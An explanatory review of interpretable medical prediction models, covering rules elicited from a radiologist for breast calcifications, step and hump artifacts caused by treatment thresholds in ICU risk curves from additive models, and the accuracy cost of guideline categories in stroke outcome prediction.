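The formula for biopsy is equally explicit, so one can list the cases in which Ruiz would recommend a biopsy or follow-up without being highly suspicious. These are three of the 32 top-level combinations: associated findings alone, a suspicious change with a suspicious amount, and a suspicious change with a suspicious appearance. Kovalerchuk and colleagues point out that these patients might be able to avoid surgery. A radiologist would struggle to produce such a list from memory, so the interview was useful even before anyone compared it with data.

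### Rules from 156 patients

For the second model, the researchers used 156 cases in which pathologists had confirmed the diagnosis, 77 malignant and 79 benign. They added breast tissue density and the Le Gal type, a classification of calcifications by shape, to the 11 features. A program searched the cases for if–then rules. It kept a rule if its conditions were statistically significant at the 5% level and enough of the cases that met them had the predicted diagnosis.

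Kovalerchuk, Ruiz and colleagues (1998) give examples of both kinds of rule in *Prototype Internet consultation system for radiologists*. The table compares one of each.

| | Rule from the interview | Rule from the data |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | Number per cm² is large | Total number is more than 30 |
| Second condition | Total number is large | Volume is more than 5 cm³ |
| Third condition | Irregularity in shape is marked | Density is moderate |
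| Conclusion | Highly suspicious for malignancy | Malignant |

Both rules are explainable in the 2020 chapter's sense. To find out whether Ruiz also accepted the rule from the data, the researchers asked him to comment on it.

The radiologist doubted the rule, although it had diagnosed every test case correctly. He commented that it "might have promise, but I would consider it risky." He said he would trust two other rules. One predicts cancer if variation in shape is marked, irregularity is moderate and the number per square centimetre is between 10 and 20. It was also 100% accurate on test cases. The other predicts a benign result if variation in size is moderate and both variation and irregularity in shape are mild. It was 92.86% accurate.

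Ruiz had good reason to be unimpressed by a score of 100%. An accuracy of 92.86% is 13 out of 14, which suggests that each rule applied to only a few patients. If the rule he called risky also applied to 14 patients, it would get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts even if it were right only 81% of the time. The program had also searched through many possible rules, and some will fit a small sample by luck.

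His interview answers also suggest a medical reason. Under his formula, a large volume makes the amount suspicious, but density alone does not make the appearance suspicious. A patient with only the three findings in the rule would therefore not be highly suspicious or even need a biopsy. But the formula gives no more support to the first rule he trusted. Marked variation in shape makes the appearance suspicious, but a number between 10 and 20, even if it counts as large, makes the amount suspicious only if the total or the volume is also large. Perhaps Ruiz assumed that such patients usually have other signs. A formal comparison of the two models would have flagged both rules, but he objected to only one.

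### Accuracy and unclassified cases

The researchers tested the rules in a round-robin, holding out cases in turn and diagnosing them with rules learned from the rest. They did this at three levels of confidence. At the 0.75 level, for example, a rule qualified only if at least 75% of the cases that met its conditions had the diagnosis it predicted. If no rule gave a diagnosis, the program left the case unclassified.

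| Confidence level | Rules | Unclassified | Classified | Wrong | Accuracy on classified cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 44 | 17 | 139 | 25 | 82% |
| 0.85 | 30 | 46 | 110 | 11 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 18 | 68 | 88 | 3 | 96.6% |

The highest accuracy applies to only 56% of the patients. Between the first level and the third, errors fell from 25 to 3, but correct diagnoses also fell, from 114 to 85. A radiologist might accept that trade-off from a program that provides a second opinion and reports when it cannot classify a case, though those may be the cases where she most wants help.

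The 1998 paper's counts of correct diagnoses at the two higher levels are too large for a total of 156 cases, although its counts of errors and unclassified cases agree with each other and with the percentages. More seriously, its table lists the three remaining errors as missed cancers, which are usually much worse than false alarms, while the text calls them false alarms. The table is probably right, because elsewhere the paper gives three as the lowest number of missed cancers for this method.

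Kovalerchuk and colleagues also compared the rules with other methods. A neural network scored 100% on the cases it had learned from but only 66% in the round-robin. That isn't directly comparable with the rules' 82%, which excludes 17 cases they left unclassified, because the network had to diagnose all 156 patients. But even if all 17 count as errors, the rules still get 73%, which is better than this network. Decision trees scored between 76% and 82%, and linear discriminant analysis, which separates the two classes with a weighted sum of the kind that Kovalerchuk objects to, scored 76%. The researchers tested both methods on the same data they had used to build them, so these scores are probably too high, but nobody can tell by how much without a test on held-out cases.

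### Where "large" begins

After the 1998 paper, the team concentrated on contradictions. *Consistent knowledge discovery in medical diagnosis* (Kovalerchuk, Vityaev and Ruiz, 2000) describes how to find and remove them. *Consistent and complete data and "expert" mining in medicine* (Kovalerchuck, Vitaev and Ruiz, 2001) calls a diagnostic system consistent if its rules, the expert's rules and the database of confirmed cases do not contradict one another, and complete if it can classify all combinations of the features, or as many as possible.

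If both models use the same eleven yes-or-no features, a computer can check all 2,048 combinations and list those on which the models disagree. Few explanation methods give such a definite result. The expert can then review these combinations and decide which model to trust.

But the two models do not start with the same features. One uses "large" where the other uses "more than 30", and somebody has to decide whether these mean the same thing before comparing the models. If the models then disagree about a patient with 35 calcifications, Ruiz's view of which findings indicate cancer may differ from the pattern in the data, or he may not think of 35 as large. Every interview question described the findings as large or not large, so Ruiz never had to give a number, and his answers cannot show which explanation is right.

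Comparing several radiologists would not necessarily reveal the difference either. In their early conference paper *Monotonicity and Logical Analysis of Data* (1996), Kovalerchuk, Triantaphyllou and Ruiz suggest that each radiologist could work out a personal function and compare it with a gold standard to find strengths and weaknesses. Suppose two radiologists give identical answers in the interview, but one considers more than 25 calcifications large and the other more than 40. Their functions would match, but they could still disagree about a patient with 30.

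The team knew that radiologists apply many of their terms subjectively. Kovalerchuk, Triantaphyllou and colleagues (1997), in *Fuzzy Logic in Computer-Aided Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, used fuzzy sets to describe masses that fall between "lobulated" and "microlobulated". As a next step, they proposed blinded comparison studies, which could show where different radiologists begin to apply a term. The comparison of the two models involved only one radiologist, who supplied the expert rules and judged the mined ones, so it could not address this question. The web version of the system was meant to let radiologists compare their rules with their colleagues', but in 1998 the researchers were still working to add rules from anyone other than Ruiz, who was also testing the system.

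The mismatch was therefore only partly resolved. Ruiz could check a rule containing the number 30 because he understood what it measured, and his comments were specific enough for someone else to examine. But neither he nor the program established that a "large" number of calcifications begins at 30.

### Later uses

Two of the original researchers returned to the comparison a decade later in *Probabilistic Dynamic Logic of Phenomena and Cognition* (Vityaev, Kovalerchuk and colleagues, 2011). They treat the rules from the data as an approximation of Ruiz's model and repeat his comments on three of them. They again report 156 cases, but count 73 as malignant, 77 as benign, 2 as highly suspicious and 4 as mixed. They give an accuracy of 86% with 22 cases unclassified, so the results depend somewhat on how the researchers labelled the cases and selected the rules. Treating the rules as an approximation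 also changes the purpose of the comparison. A rule that is right about cancer but contradicts Ruiz would count as a bad approximation, even though it might be the most valuable thing in the data.

Torvik and Triantaphyllou (2002), in *Minimizing the Average Query Complexity of Learning Monotone Boolean Functions*, looked for ways to reduce the average number of questions in the interview instead of the worst case. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) cites the 1996 method in connection with a different problem, finding out which sets of criteria a decision-maker considers sufficient to put an option in a higher category. Kovalerchuk also used monotone functions to display data. *Visual data mining using monotone Boolean functions* (Schwing, Kovalerchuk and Delizy, 2004) uses the ordered chains of cases as a layout for showing patients' yes-or-no symptoms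 on a flat screen.

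## Risk curves and treatment thresholds in intensive care

Ruiz never had to say at what number "large" begins. One way to look for such a boundary is to plot a model's estimates of risk against a measurement and see where the curve turns upwards. Researchers have done this for patients in intensive care, and several of the curves have jumps or peaks at round numbers. The researchers suspect that doctors start treatment at those numbers, in which case the curves partly reflect medical habits.

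### Models that add up curves

The curves come from *generalized additive models*, which have the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features and y is the outcome, such as 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. Each f is a *shape function*, the curve that gives one feature's contribution to the prediction. The function g turns the probability into a score on a scale with no upper or lower limit, usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Each curve averages zero over the patients in the data, so a positive value raises the risk relative to the baseline β₀ and a negative value lowers it. A weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

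Suppose the baseline is −2, which corresponds to a 12% risk of death. A patient's age contributes +0.5, his blood pressure −0.1 and his kidney function +0.4, so his score is −1.2 and his risk is 23%. Anyone can check this prediction by looking up three points on three curves and adding them. Some models also include terms for pairs of features. In an example from *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), two features contribute −0.36 and 0.13 and the pair contributes 0.25, which raises the predicted probability from 44% to 50.5%. (The paper gives 49.5%, because of a slip in the sign of the total.)

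The most popular program of this kind for medical data is the *explainable boosting machine*, which builds its curves from small decision trees. Each tree splits one feature at a cut such as 150 mmHg, then moves the score slightly up on one side and slightly down on the other. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* explains that the program goes through the features in turn and makes very small corrections, so their order does not matter. After thousands of rounds, the trees for one feature add up to a curve made of many fine steps, which can climb gradually or jump. The program also repeats the training on different samples of the patients, averages the resulting curves and uses their spread to draw error bars.

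Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replaced the trees with a small neural network for each feature and trained all the networks together. Ordinary networks tended to smooth over jumps, so they designed a unit whose output can change steeply when the input changes slightly. They tested the models on predicting deaths in intensive care, using an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. The neural additive model scored 0.830, the explainable boosting machine 0.835 and logistic regression, which has only straight lines, 0.791. An unrestricted neural network scored 0.832 and the best unrestricted model 0.844, so restricting the models to curves reduced accuracy only slightly.

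SHAP scores summarise a model that may be far more complicated than the scores themselves. An additive model consists of its curves, and Agarwal and colleagues stress that these describe exactly how it makes its predictions. A doctor who sees a jump at 175 mmHg can be sure that it is in the model, though she still has to find out why.

### How treatment can put a step in a smooth curve

Imagine a hospital where the risk of dying without treatment rises smoothly with systolic pressure. It is 8% at 160 mmHg and changes by 0.2 percentage points with each mmHg. A treatment halves this risk, but its complications add 4 points. The doctors treat everyone at 180 or above and nobody below. (All the figures are invented.)

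| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Treated? | Risk in the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6.0% | 7.0% | No | 6.0% |
| 160 | 8.0% | 8.0% | No | 8.0% |
| 170 | 10.0% | 9.0% | No | 10.0% |
| 179 | 11.8% | 9.9% | No | 11.8% |
| 180 | 12.0% | 10.0% | Yes | 10.0% |
| 190 | 14.0% | 11.0% | Yes | 11.0% |
| 200 | 16.0% | 12.0% | Yes | 12.0% |

The recorded risk drops by nearly 2 points at 180 and does not return to 11.8% until 198, although nothing changes in the body at 180. An additive model trained on these records would learn that a pressure of 180 is as safe as one of 170. That is a correct forecast for this hospital, because the patients at 180 will get the treatment. It would be dangerous as a guide to who needs treatment, because an untreated patient at 180 would have a risk of 12%.

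In this hospital, treatment does more good than harm above 160, which is where Evans and Rose would have put the threshold for high blood pressure. If the doctors had treated everyone at 160 or above, the recorded curve would have a bend there but no step. If they had started too early, at 150, the recorded risk would jump there from 5.8% to 7%. So if treatment caused a step, the step's direction indicates whether doctors treat too late or too early.

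Real doctors follow thresholds less strictly. If the share of patients they treat rises evenly from none at 175 to all at 185, the step becomes a hump. The recorded risk climbs to about 11.1% near 178, falls to 10.5% at 185 and then rises again.

### Creatinine, sodium and other blood tests

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, simulated eight such cases, combining four types of treatment benefit with strict or loose use of a threshold. They then used explainable boosting machines to search hospital data for the steps and humps that the simulations had produced. A hump is paradoxical because, beyond its peak, patients with worse test results are less likely to die.

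One dataset covers pneumonia patients in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The other three are successive versions of MIMIC, a database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays that included intensive care. The versions are not independent samples, because the second incorporates the first.

To test for a step at a given value, Lengerich and colleagues replace the jump in the curve with a straight ramp between the neighbouring cut points. They then compare how probable the observed deaths are under each version:

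T = log P(Y | X, curve with the jump) − log P(Y | X, curve with the ramp),

where X stands for the patients' features and Y for their outcomes. A large T is evidence for a jump. If the comparison uses the same patients as the training, however, it favours the jump, because the program fitted the jump to those patients and nobody refitted the ramp. To test for a hump, the researchers take the slope of the curve at each point, keep only its sign, and look for a place where the signs change from plus to minus. They ignore valleys, which usually mark a healthy range.

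Lengerich and colleagues' main example is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. APACHE II and SOFA, two scores for grading how ill a patient is, both have a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL. Under APACHE II, the points only go up as creatinine rises. In the newest version of MIMIC, the risk of death peaks at about 3.5 and then falls, and they report that patients with severely raised creatinine have a lower risk than patients with healthy levels. In the pneumonia data, too, creatinine above 5 is associated with better survival. These curves adjust for the other features, such as age.

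The table lists other patterns that they found.

| Measurement | Data | Shape of the risk curve |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen (another sign of kidney trouble) | Pneumonia | Rises rapidly from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then flat to 80 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | MIMIC | Sharp rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL in the oldest version, much weaker in newer ones |
| Sodium | All versions of MIMIC | Rises above 145 mEq/L, falls from 150, and is lower above 155 than at 145 |
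| Age | MIMIC | Jumps at 50, 55 and 60 have smoothed out over time, but one at 80 remains |
| Systolic pressure | Pneumonia | Jumps up as pressure falls below 80 mmHg |

The newest MIMIC data also record treatments, so the researchers could check whether treatment changes where risk does. Water and electrolyte use increases at sodium levels around 150, where the risk begins to fall. Continuous dialysis use rises sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. This supports their explanation, but the match is inexact, since the risk peaks at a creatinine level of 3.5, where dialysis use does not jump.

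The creatinine hump could also arise without a treatment threshold. People on long-term dialysis can live for years with creatinine above 5, and may be in intensive care for something unrelated to their kidneys. A patient whose creatinine has risen to 3.5 in two days may be dying. If the highest values come mostly from dialysis patients, the risk curve will fall there even if doctors treat everyone perfectly.

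The jump in risk at a systolic pressure of 80 is harder to explain by treatment. Lengerich and colleagues take it as a sign that doctors follow a threshold. But patients below 80 would presumably get more treatment, and in the invented hospital, late but helpful treatment lowers the risk on the treated side. Here the risk is higher below 80. Either the treatment does more harm than good near 80, or something else caused the jump.

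### Systolic pressure at 175, 200 and 225

Agarwal and colleagues' risk curve for the oldest version of MIMIC is lowest near a blood pressure of 120 mmHg and rises on both sides, as doctors would expect. It also has jumps at the high end, where the risk climbs as pressure approaches 175, 200 and 225 and drops a little just above each value. They attribute this pattern to doctors, who "probably" begin more aggressive treatment at each level. Guidelines place hypertension at 130 or 140, well below all three values, so a reader who took the jumps as the model's definition of "high" would get a definition that doesn't match the guidelines.

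The same curves also fall at very high levels of bilirubin and urea, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that dialysis and other critical care are the cause. They explain the low risk of patients with AIDS differently, saying that AIDS is treatable compared with other reasons for entering intensive care, so a patient admitted for it probably doesn't have something worse. This effect comes from which patients are in the unit and doesn't require a change in treatment at a threshold.

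Unlike Lengerich and colleagues with creatinine, Agarwal and colleagues did not compare the blood-pressure curve with treatment rates. The jumps also may not be in the data. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted several kinds of additive model to the same patients. The explainable boosting machine had the three dips, but a model made of smooth curves, called splines, and a model that penalises jumps did not. The three models scored 83.4%, 82.8% and 83.4% respectively, where 100% is perfect, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer one curve to another.

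Chang and colleagues then kept the real patients' features but replaced the outcomes with ones generated by the smooth spline model, so the true curve for systolic pressure had no jumps. The tree-based models still learned an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. At least two of the three steps can therefore appear even when no treatment threshold has affected the outcomes.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless recommend tree-based models, because smooth models miss real jumps in the data. For example, the risk drops suddenly at exactly 332 on a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. Most of the healthier patients had no measurement, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The boosting machine's curve showed the drop, while the spline model's whole curve between 300 and 600 bent to fit it. In simulations with five kinds of true curve,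 boosting machines also did slightly better than splines in their worst cases, averaged over six datasets. On the intensive-care data, though, splines did better, scoring 72.7 against 61.2 on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best.

Different versions of the same program can produce different curves. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the developers changed the default training method in February 2024, partly by adding a smoothing stage, and the changes may alter the learned curves. Researchers who used "default settings" before and after that date may therefore disagree about a step in a curve.

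### Too few patients, or too many round numbers

Few patients have a systolic pressure near 225, so the curve can jump there by chance. Even the 2-point difference in the invented hospital would be hard to detect. With risks of about 11%, the standard error of the difference between two groups of *n* patients is √(2 × 0.11 × 0.89 / *n*). For a difference of 2 points to be twice its standard error, each group needs nearly 2,000 patients, all with pressures close to 180.

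Lengerich and colleagues accept that some of the apparent steps in their curves may reflect sparse data. They therefore retrain the model on 100 resampled versions of the data and show how much the curves vary, so that readers can discount the uncertain stretches. This guards against steps that depend on a handful of patients, but not against false jumps that the method itself puts in the same place every time, because those will appear with the resampled data too.

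In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) call error bars from resampling "only heuristically justified" and derive confidence intervals from statistical theory instead. Their proofs assume that each true curve has a limited slope, which excludes real jumps, so the intervals are of little help in deciding whether a jump is real.

Rounding could also produce steps. A nurse who reads a dial may write down 175 or 200 where a monitor would record 177 or 198. If the patients measured by hand differ from the rest, perhaps because they are less ill, the risk will change at the round numbers for reasons unrelated to treatment. Lengerich and colleagues discuss sparse data among their limitations but not rounding. Checking how far a dip extends could help identify its cause. Rounding or filled-in values should affect the risk at a single value, as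 in the drop at 332, whereas a treatment that starts at 175 should also help patients at 178.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues noticed in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that 91% of the patients in their pneumonia data had a recorded heart rate of 0, and that none had one between 40 and 120. Apparently the hospitals' staff had considered every rate in that range normal and entered it as 0. For most patients, the column therefore records the staff's judgement that the heart rate was normal instead of a measurement in beats per minute. No model could learn from it where a normal heart rate ends, because the staff applied their own limits when they entered the data.

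### What a doctor can conclude from a step

Agarwal and colleagues warn that additive models, including theirs, are not causal. The curves show how the model predicts, but not why it learned a pattern or what would happen if a doctor lowered a patient's blood pressure. Lengerich and colleagues agree that only prospective studies could establish that a threshold harms patients. But they argue that the usual approach of trying to remove every effect of treatment from the data before drawing conclusions discards useful evidence. They see a step or hump in a curve as a reason to investigate, and perhaps to offer a treatment to patients with less extreme results.

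With more information about a step, statisticians can use it to measure the effect of a treatment. In a *regression discontinuity* design, they compare patients just above and just below a treatment threshold, who should otherwise be similar. *Bayesian regression discontinuity designs* gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol and have a treatment threshold of a 20% predicted risk of heart disease. If family doctors prescribed statins to everyone above 20% and nobody below, the sudden change in cholesterol at 20% would be the average effect of the drug on patients at the threshold.

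Doctors do act at round numbers, though not that strictly. *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance* found that 9.7% of British patients with a risk score of 19 had a statin prescription, compared with 18.1% of those with a score of 20. In practices that followed the guideline more closely, the figures were 13.3% and 32.7%. If treatment rates rise by only 9 percentage points, a drug that lowers the risk of death by 2 points will leave a step of less than 0.2 points in the records. The step will be visible only if doctors change their behaviour abruptly or the treatment has a very large effect. Dialysis might produce a visible step, but without treatment rates nobody can tell whether anything doctors do at 175 mmHg would.

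Where treatment does explain a curve, "high risk" in the model means high risk after the usual care. The asthma patients described earlier are not the only example. In the pneumonia data, Lengerich and colleagues estimate that asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. Using the model's predictions to send "low-risk" patients home would mean discharging the kind of patients who survived because they stayed in hospital. A system that used the model to set treatment goals could also aim for a creatinine level above 5, since patients with that level do well.

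Additive models make this kind of error easier to find and correct. Caruana and colleagues recall that researchers on a 1990s pneumonia project rejected their most accurate neural networks because nobody could tell what the networks had learned besides the asthma pattern. With an additive model, an expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it as a positive risk. Software can also force a curve to rise throughout. InterpretML recommends doing this after training, because a model constrained during training may move the pattern into a correlated feature, where the expert will not see it. The edited model will predict deaths under current care less accurately, which is acceptable if its purpose is to decide who needs care. But the expert has to choose the curve's new height from medical knowledge, because the records contain few untreated patients from whom to estimate it.

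## Stroke prediction with guideline categories

An additive model can learn doctors' thresholds from hospital records without anyone intending it. Researchers can also add thresholds deliberately, by replacing each measurement with a category before training. The model then uses terms that doctors know, but it can no longer distinguish a blood pressure of 141 from one of 199.

In *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds*, Zihni, Cisek and colleagues (2026) tested guideline categories on patients with ischaemic stroke, where a clot blocks an artery in the brain. They had previously shown a model and its SHAP scores to 12 stroke clinicians, who could change a patient's values and watch the scores move. Eight thought that exact figures for blood pressure, cholesterol and blood glucose added needless detail and made the model harder to understand. Small changes in a reading visibly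 altered the scores, although the clinicians saw no medical difference. Six suggested training two models, one with exact values and one with clinical cut-offs.

### Where the stroke guidelines draw the lines

The patients came from a registry of stroke care in Czechia, Bulgaria, Poland, Greece and Romania. The researchers excluded most of the 81,735 records, including those of patients who died in hospital or had no recorded outcome at 90 days, which left 3,017. The models predict whether a patient will score above 2 on the modified Rankin Scale 90 days after the stroke. The scale runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), and a score above 2 means that the patient needs help with daily life or has died.

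Treatment affects which measurements matter, so Zihni and colleagues divided the patients into three groups. Some had thrombolysis, in which a drug dissolves the clot. Others had thrombectomy, in which a doctor removes the clot through a catheter, with or without thrombolysis. The rest had neither. For each group, the researchers trained one model on exact values and another on categories, using CatBoost, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They took the thresholds for blood pressure, glucose and cholesterol from American stroke guidelines, and those for age and severity from earlier stroke studies. The table lists some of the categories for the thrombolysis group.

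| Measurement | Categories | Median patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | Under 65; 65–79; 80 and over | 73 |
| Stroke severity (NIHSS, 0–42) | Under 6; 6–15; 16 and over | 5 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Up to 110; 110–179; 180 and over | 160 |
| Blood glucose (mg/dL) | Under 60; 60–140; over 140 | 121 |
| Cholesterol (mg/dL) | Under 70; 70–100; over 100 | 47 |
| Arrival to thrombolysis (minutes) | Up to 15; 15–30; 30–45; over 45 | 22 |

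A median of 47 would be extremely low for total cholesterol. The thresholds of 70 and 100 are common targets for LDL cholesterol, but the paper does not specify which type the registry recorded.

The top category for systolic pressure starts at 180, far above any guideline's threshold for hypertension, because it is meant for decisions about stroke treatment. Thrombolysis can cause bleeding in the brain, and very high pressure makes that more likely. For patients who had neither treatment, the top category starts at 220, so pressures of 138 and 215 fall in the same category. If those patients' pressures follow a bell curve with the reported median and spread, about 95% of them are between 110 and 220, so the feature has the same value for nearly all of these patients and can give a model very little information.

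### What the categories cost

Zihni and colleagues split each group of patients at random 50 times, training on 80% and testing on the other 20%. They measured accuracy mainly by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with a bad outcome than to a random patient with a good one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Group | Patients | AUROC, exact values | AUROC, categories | Bad outcomes identified, exact values | Bad outcomes identified, categories |
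|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither treatment | 512 | 0.820 | 0.802 | 51.4% | 49.1% |
| Thrombolysis | 1,981 | 0.807 | 0.785 | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| Thrombectomy | 524 | 0.812 | 0.797 | 62.3% | 63.3% |

Only the thrombolysis group showed a statistically significant loss. In that group 528 patients had a bad outcome, so a drop of 6 percentage points means the model would miss about 33 more of them. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the bad outcomes identified in this group, 39.3% and 32.0%.

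The AUROC fell by 0.018 and 0.015 in the other two groups, compared with 0.022 for thrombolysis. Zihni and colleagues call the two models statistically indistinguishable in those two groups and conclude that guideline categories are a viable choice. But each group has only about a quarter as many patients as the thrombolysis group, which makes a loss of the same size harder to detect. The results are therefore compatible with a similar loss in all three groups. The significance test also treats the 50 test sets as independent even though they share patients, which overstates the evidence for the loss in the thrombolysis group, the only one it detected.

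The researchers also compared which features had the largest SHAP scores. Severity and age ranked near the top in all six models, and seven to ten of the top ten features were the same with and without categories. All ten matched in the thrombolysis group, where accuracy fell most, so a stable ranking doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its information.

With categories, some of the importance moved to related features. Glucose dropped out of the top ranks, while diabetes and hyperlipidaemia (raised blood fats) became more prominent. Zihni and colleagues regard this as the same medical picture described differently. The difference could still matter in practice, because a doctor can lower a patient's glucose today but cannot remove his diabetes.

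The researchers acknowledge that the study covers one registry and that two of the groups are small. They also have not yet shown the new explanations to clinicians. The case for the categories therefore rests on what clinicians disliked about exact values, and it is still unknown whether they would understand or trust the categories better.

### Pressures of 139, 141 and 199

Grouping blood pressure readings into categories loses information. Suppose, for illustration, that the log odds of a bad outcome rise by 0.02 with every mmHg of systolic blood pressure. A patient at 199 then has log odds 58 × 0.02 = 1.16 higher than a patient at 141, which multiplies the odds by e^1.16, or about 3.2. Between patients at 139 and 141, the log odds differ by only 0.04, which multiplies the odds by 1.04. Yet a threshold at 140 separates these two patients and puts the patients at 141 and 199 in the same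 category.

A model trained on the guideline categories can at best predict the average stroke risk for each patient's category. Suppose the risk is 10% at 120 mmHg, and averages 11% for patients below 140 mmHg and 19% for those at 140 or above. The model would then predict 11% for a patient at 120 mmHg.

| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Risk from the exact value | Risk from the category |
|---|---|---|
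| 120 | 10.0% | 11% |
| 139 | 14.0% | 11% |
| 141 | 14.5% | 19% |
| 199 | 35.0% | 19% |

The categories exaggerate the difference between readings of 139 and 141 and remove the difference between 141 and 199. They also pull extreme predictions towards the middle. If doctors give extra care to patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, the patient at 199 gets it under the first model, but no patient does under the second.

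The categorised model may also have made fewer high-risk predictions in the thrombolysis group. That would explain why it identified fewer bad outcomes while the share of good outcomes it classified correctly rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.5%. Lowering the risk threshold for predicting a bad outcome would identify some of the missed patients and add false alarms, but it would not restore the lost AUROC.

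The clinicians had complained about blood pressure, cholesterol and glucose, but the researchers categorised every continuous measurement they could, including age, severity and the times between stages of care. This makes it impossible to tell which categories made the predictions worse. Categorising severity is a plausible cause, because severity is one of the strongest predictors and at least half of the thrombolysis patients scored below 6, in a category that does not distinguish a score of 0 from a score of 5. Categorising only the three measurements the clinicians had complained about would have addressed the complaint more directly, perhaps with a smaller loss of performance.

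### The statisticians' objection

For decades, medical statisticians have opposed replacing measurements with categories. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) objects above all to *dichotomising*, or splitting a measurement into two groups. If the measurement follows a bell curve, splitting it at the median reduces statistical power as much as discarding a third of the patients would.

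Royston and colleagues illustrate the damage with a trial of the drug azathioprine in 207 patients with a chronic liver disease. Splitting age and bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, at their medians lowered the c-index, a version of AUROC for survival times, from 0.814 to 0.778. It also changed the drug's estimated effect, because the treated and untreated patients happened to differ in bilirubin and the analysis had to correct for it. With bilirubin in two groups, azathioprine appeared to cut the death rate by 24%, which could easily have been chance (P = 0.17). The estimate rose to 39% (P = 0.014) when the analysis used exact bilirubin values.

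In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Problems Caused by Categorizing Continuous Variables*, the biostatistician Frank Harrell objects that a patient tells her doctor her blood pressure is 162, not that it "exceeds 160". Her risk of stroke is much lower at 162 than it would be at 200. He adds that the odds ratio for "above 160" depends on how many people in the sample are above 170 or 180, so two studies can get different figures even if blood pressure has the same effect in both.

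Using more categories reduces the loss considerably. *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors* (Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues, 2016) reports models of cardiovascular risk built from the records of English family doctors and tested on Scottish patients. The c-index was 0.760 when every continuous measurement was split into two equal groups, 0.788 with three groups, 0.800 with four, 0.806 with five and 0.814 with exact values. The losses in the stroke study are roughly the same as those with three or four groups here, though the patients and outcomes are different. Models that fitted smooth curves found a net 5 to 10 more cases of cardiovascular disease per 1,000 people than models that split measurements at the median, with no increase in unnecessary treatment.

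In *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?*, Harrell himself praises a risk score that divided every laboratory value into fifths and still predicted death within 30 days with a c-index of 0.87. He thinks it would have done better without the division.

Most of this evidence comes from regression, whereas the stroke models use decision trees, which already split measurements into ranges. A tree trained on exact values can choose many of its own cutoffs, including any that a guideline recommends, so guideline categories give it no new information. They could improve its predictions only by reducing overfitting, which is a real risk with 512 patients, but the AUROC fell in that group too.

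### Why doctors still want categories

The statisticians accept that a doctor needs a dividing line to decide whether to treat. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, write that labels such as "hypertensive" are helpful in practice, but they object to using the labels as data. Royston and colleagues recommend keeping every measurement exact until the model has produced a risk score, and then dividing the score into groups. They did this with the liver patients and obtained four groups whose three-year survival chances ranged from about 25% to 90%.

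This helps a doctor decide, but it does not give her an explanation she can use. If she asks why the patient is in the highest risk group, the answer is still in mmHg and mg/dL. Collins and colleagues suggest turning the finished model into a points system for ease of use, which comes closer to a usable explanation if the system uses bands, as early warning scores do. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and translate readings into categories only when writing the explanation.

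One advantage of training on categories over these alternatives is that the explanation matches the calculation. If a model uses exact values but the explanation mentions only "pressure between 110 and 180", two patients with the same description can get different predictions, and the doctor cannot see why. The clinicians' proposal of two models has a similar drawback, because somebody would have to decide which model to believe when they disagree. In the invented example, they would give the patient at 141 risks of 14.5% and 19%.

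Using categories also resolves only part of the clinicians' original complaint. A change from 150 to 152 no longer affects the SHAP scores, but a change from 179 to 180, which is well within the usual variation between readings, can change them more than it did before.

Zihni and colleagues chose thresholds that stroke doctors know, but in most published models the categories have no such link to clinical practice. The systematic review *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* found that 67 of 118 studies categorised at least one continuous measurement, and that 56 of the 67 gave no reason for doing so.

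### Thresholds taken from the model

Guideline thresholds were not designed to predict disability after a stroke, so some researchers derive thresholds from a trained model instead. In *Explainable machine learning model reveals its decision-making process in identifying patients*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied 471 people who had had catheter ablation, which destroys the heart tissue responsible for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict who would relapse. They set the threshold for each measurement at the value where its SHAP score changed from negative to positive.

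Several thresholds looked sensible, such as 70 years for age and 130 mmHg for systolic pressure. But the threshold for NT-proBNP, a protein the heart releases under strain, was 52.28 pg/mL. Laboratories consider anything up to 125 normal, and more than three-quarters of the patients were above 52.28. Ma and colleagues call this "clearly an incorrect outcome" and advise doctors to use their experience to catch such errors.

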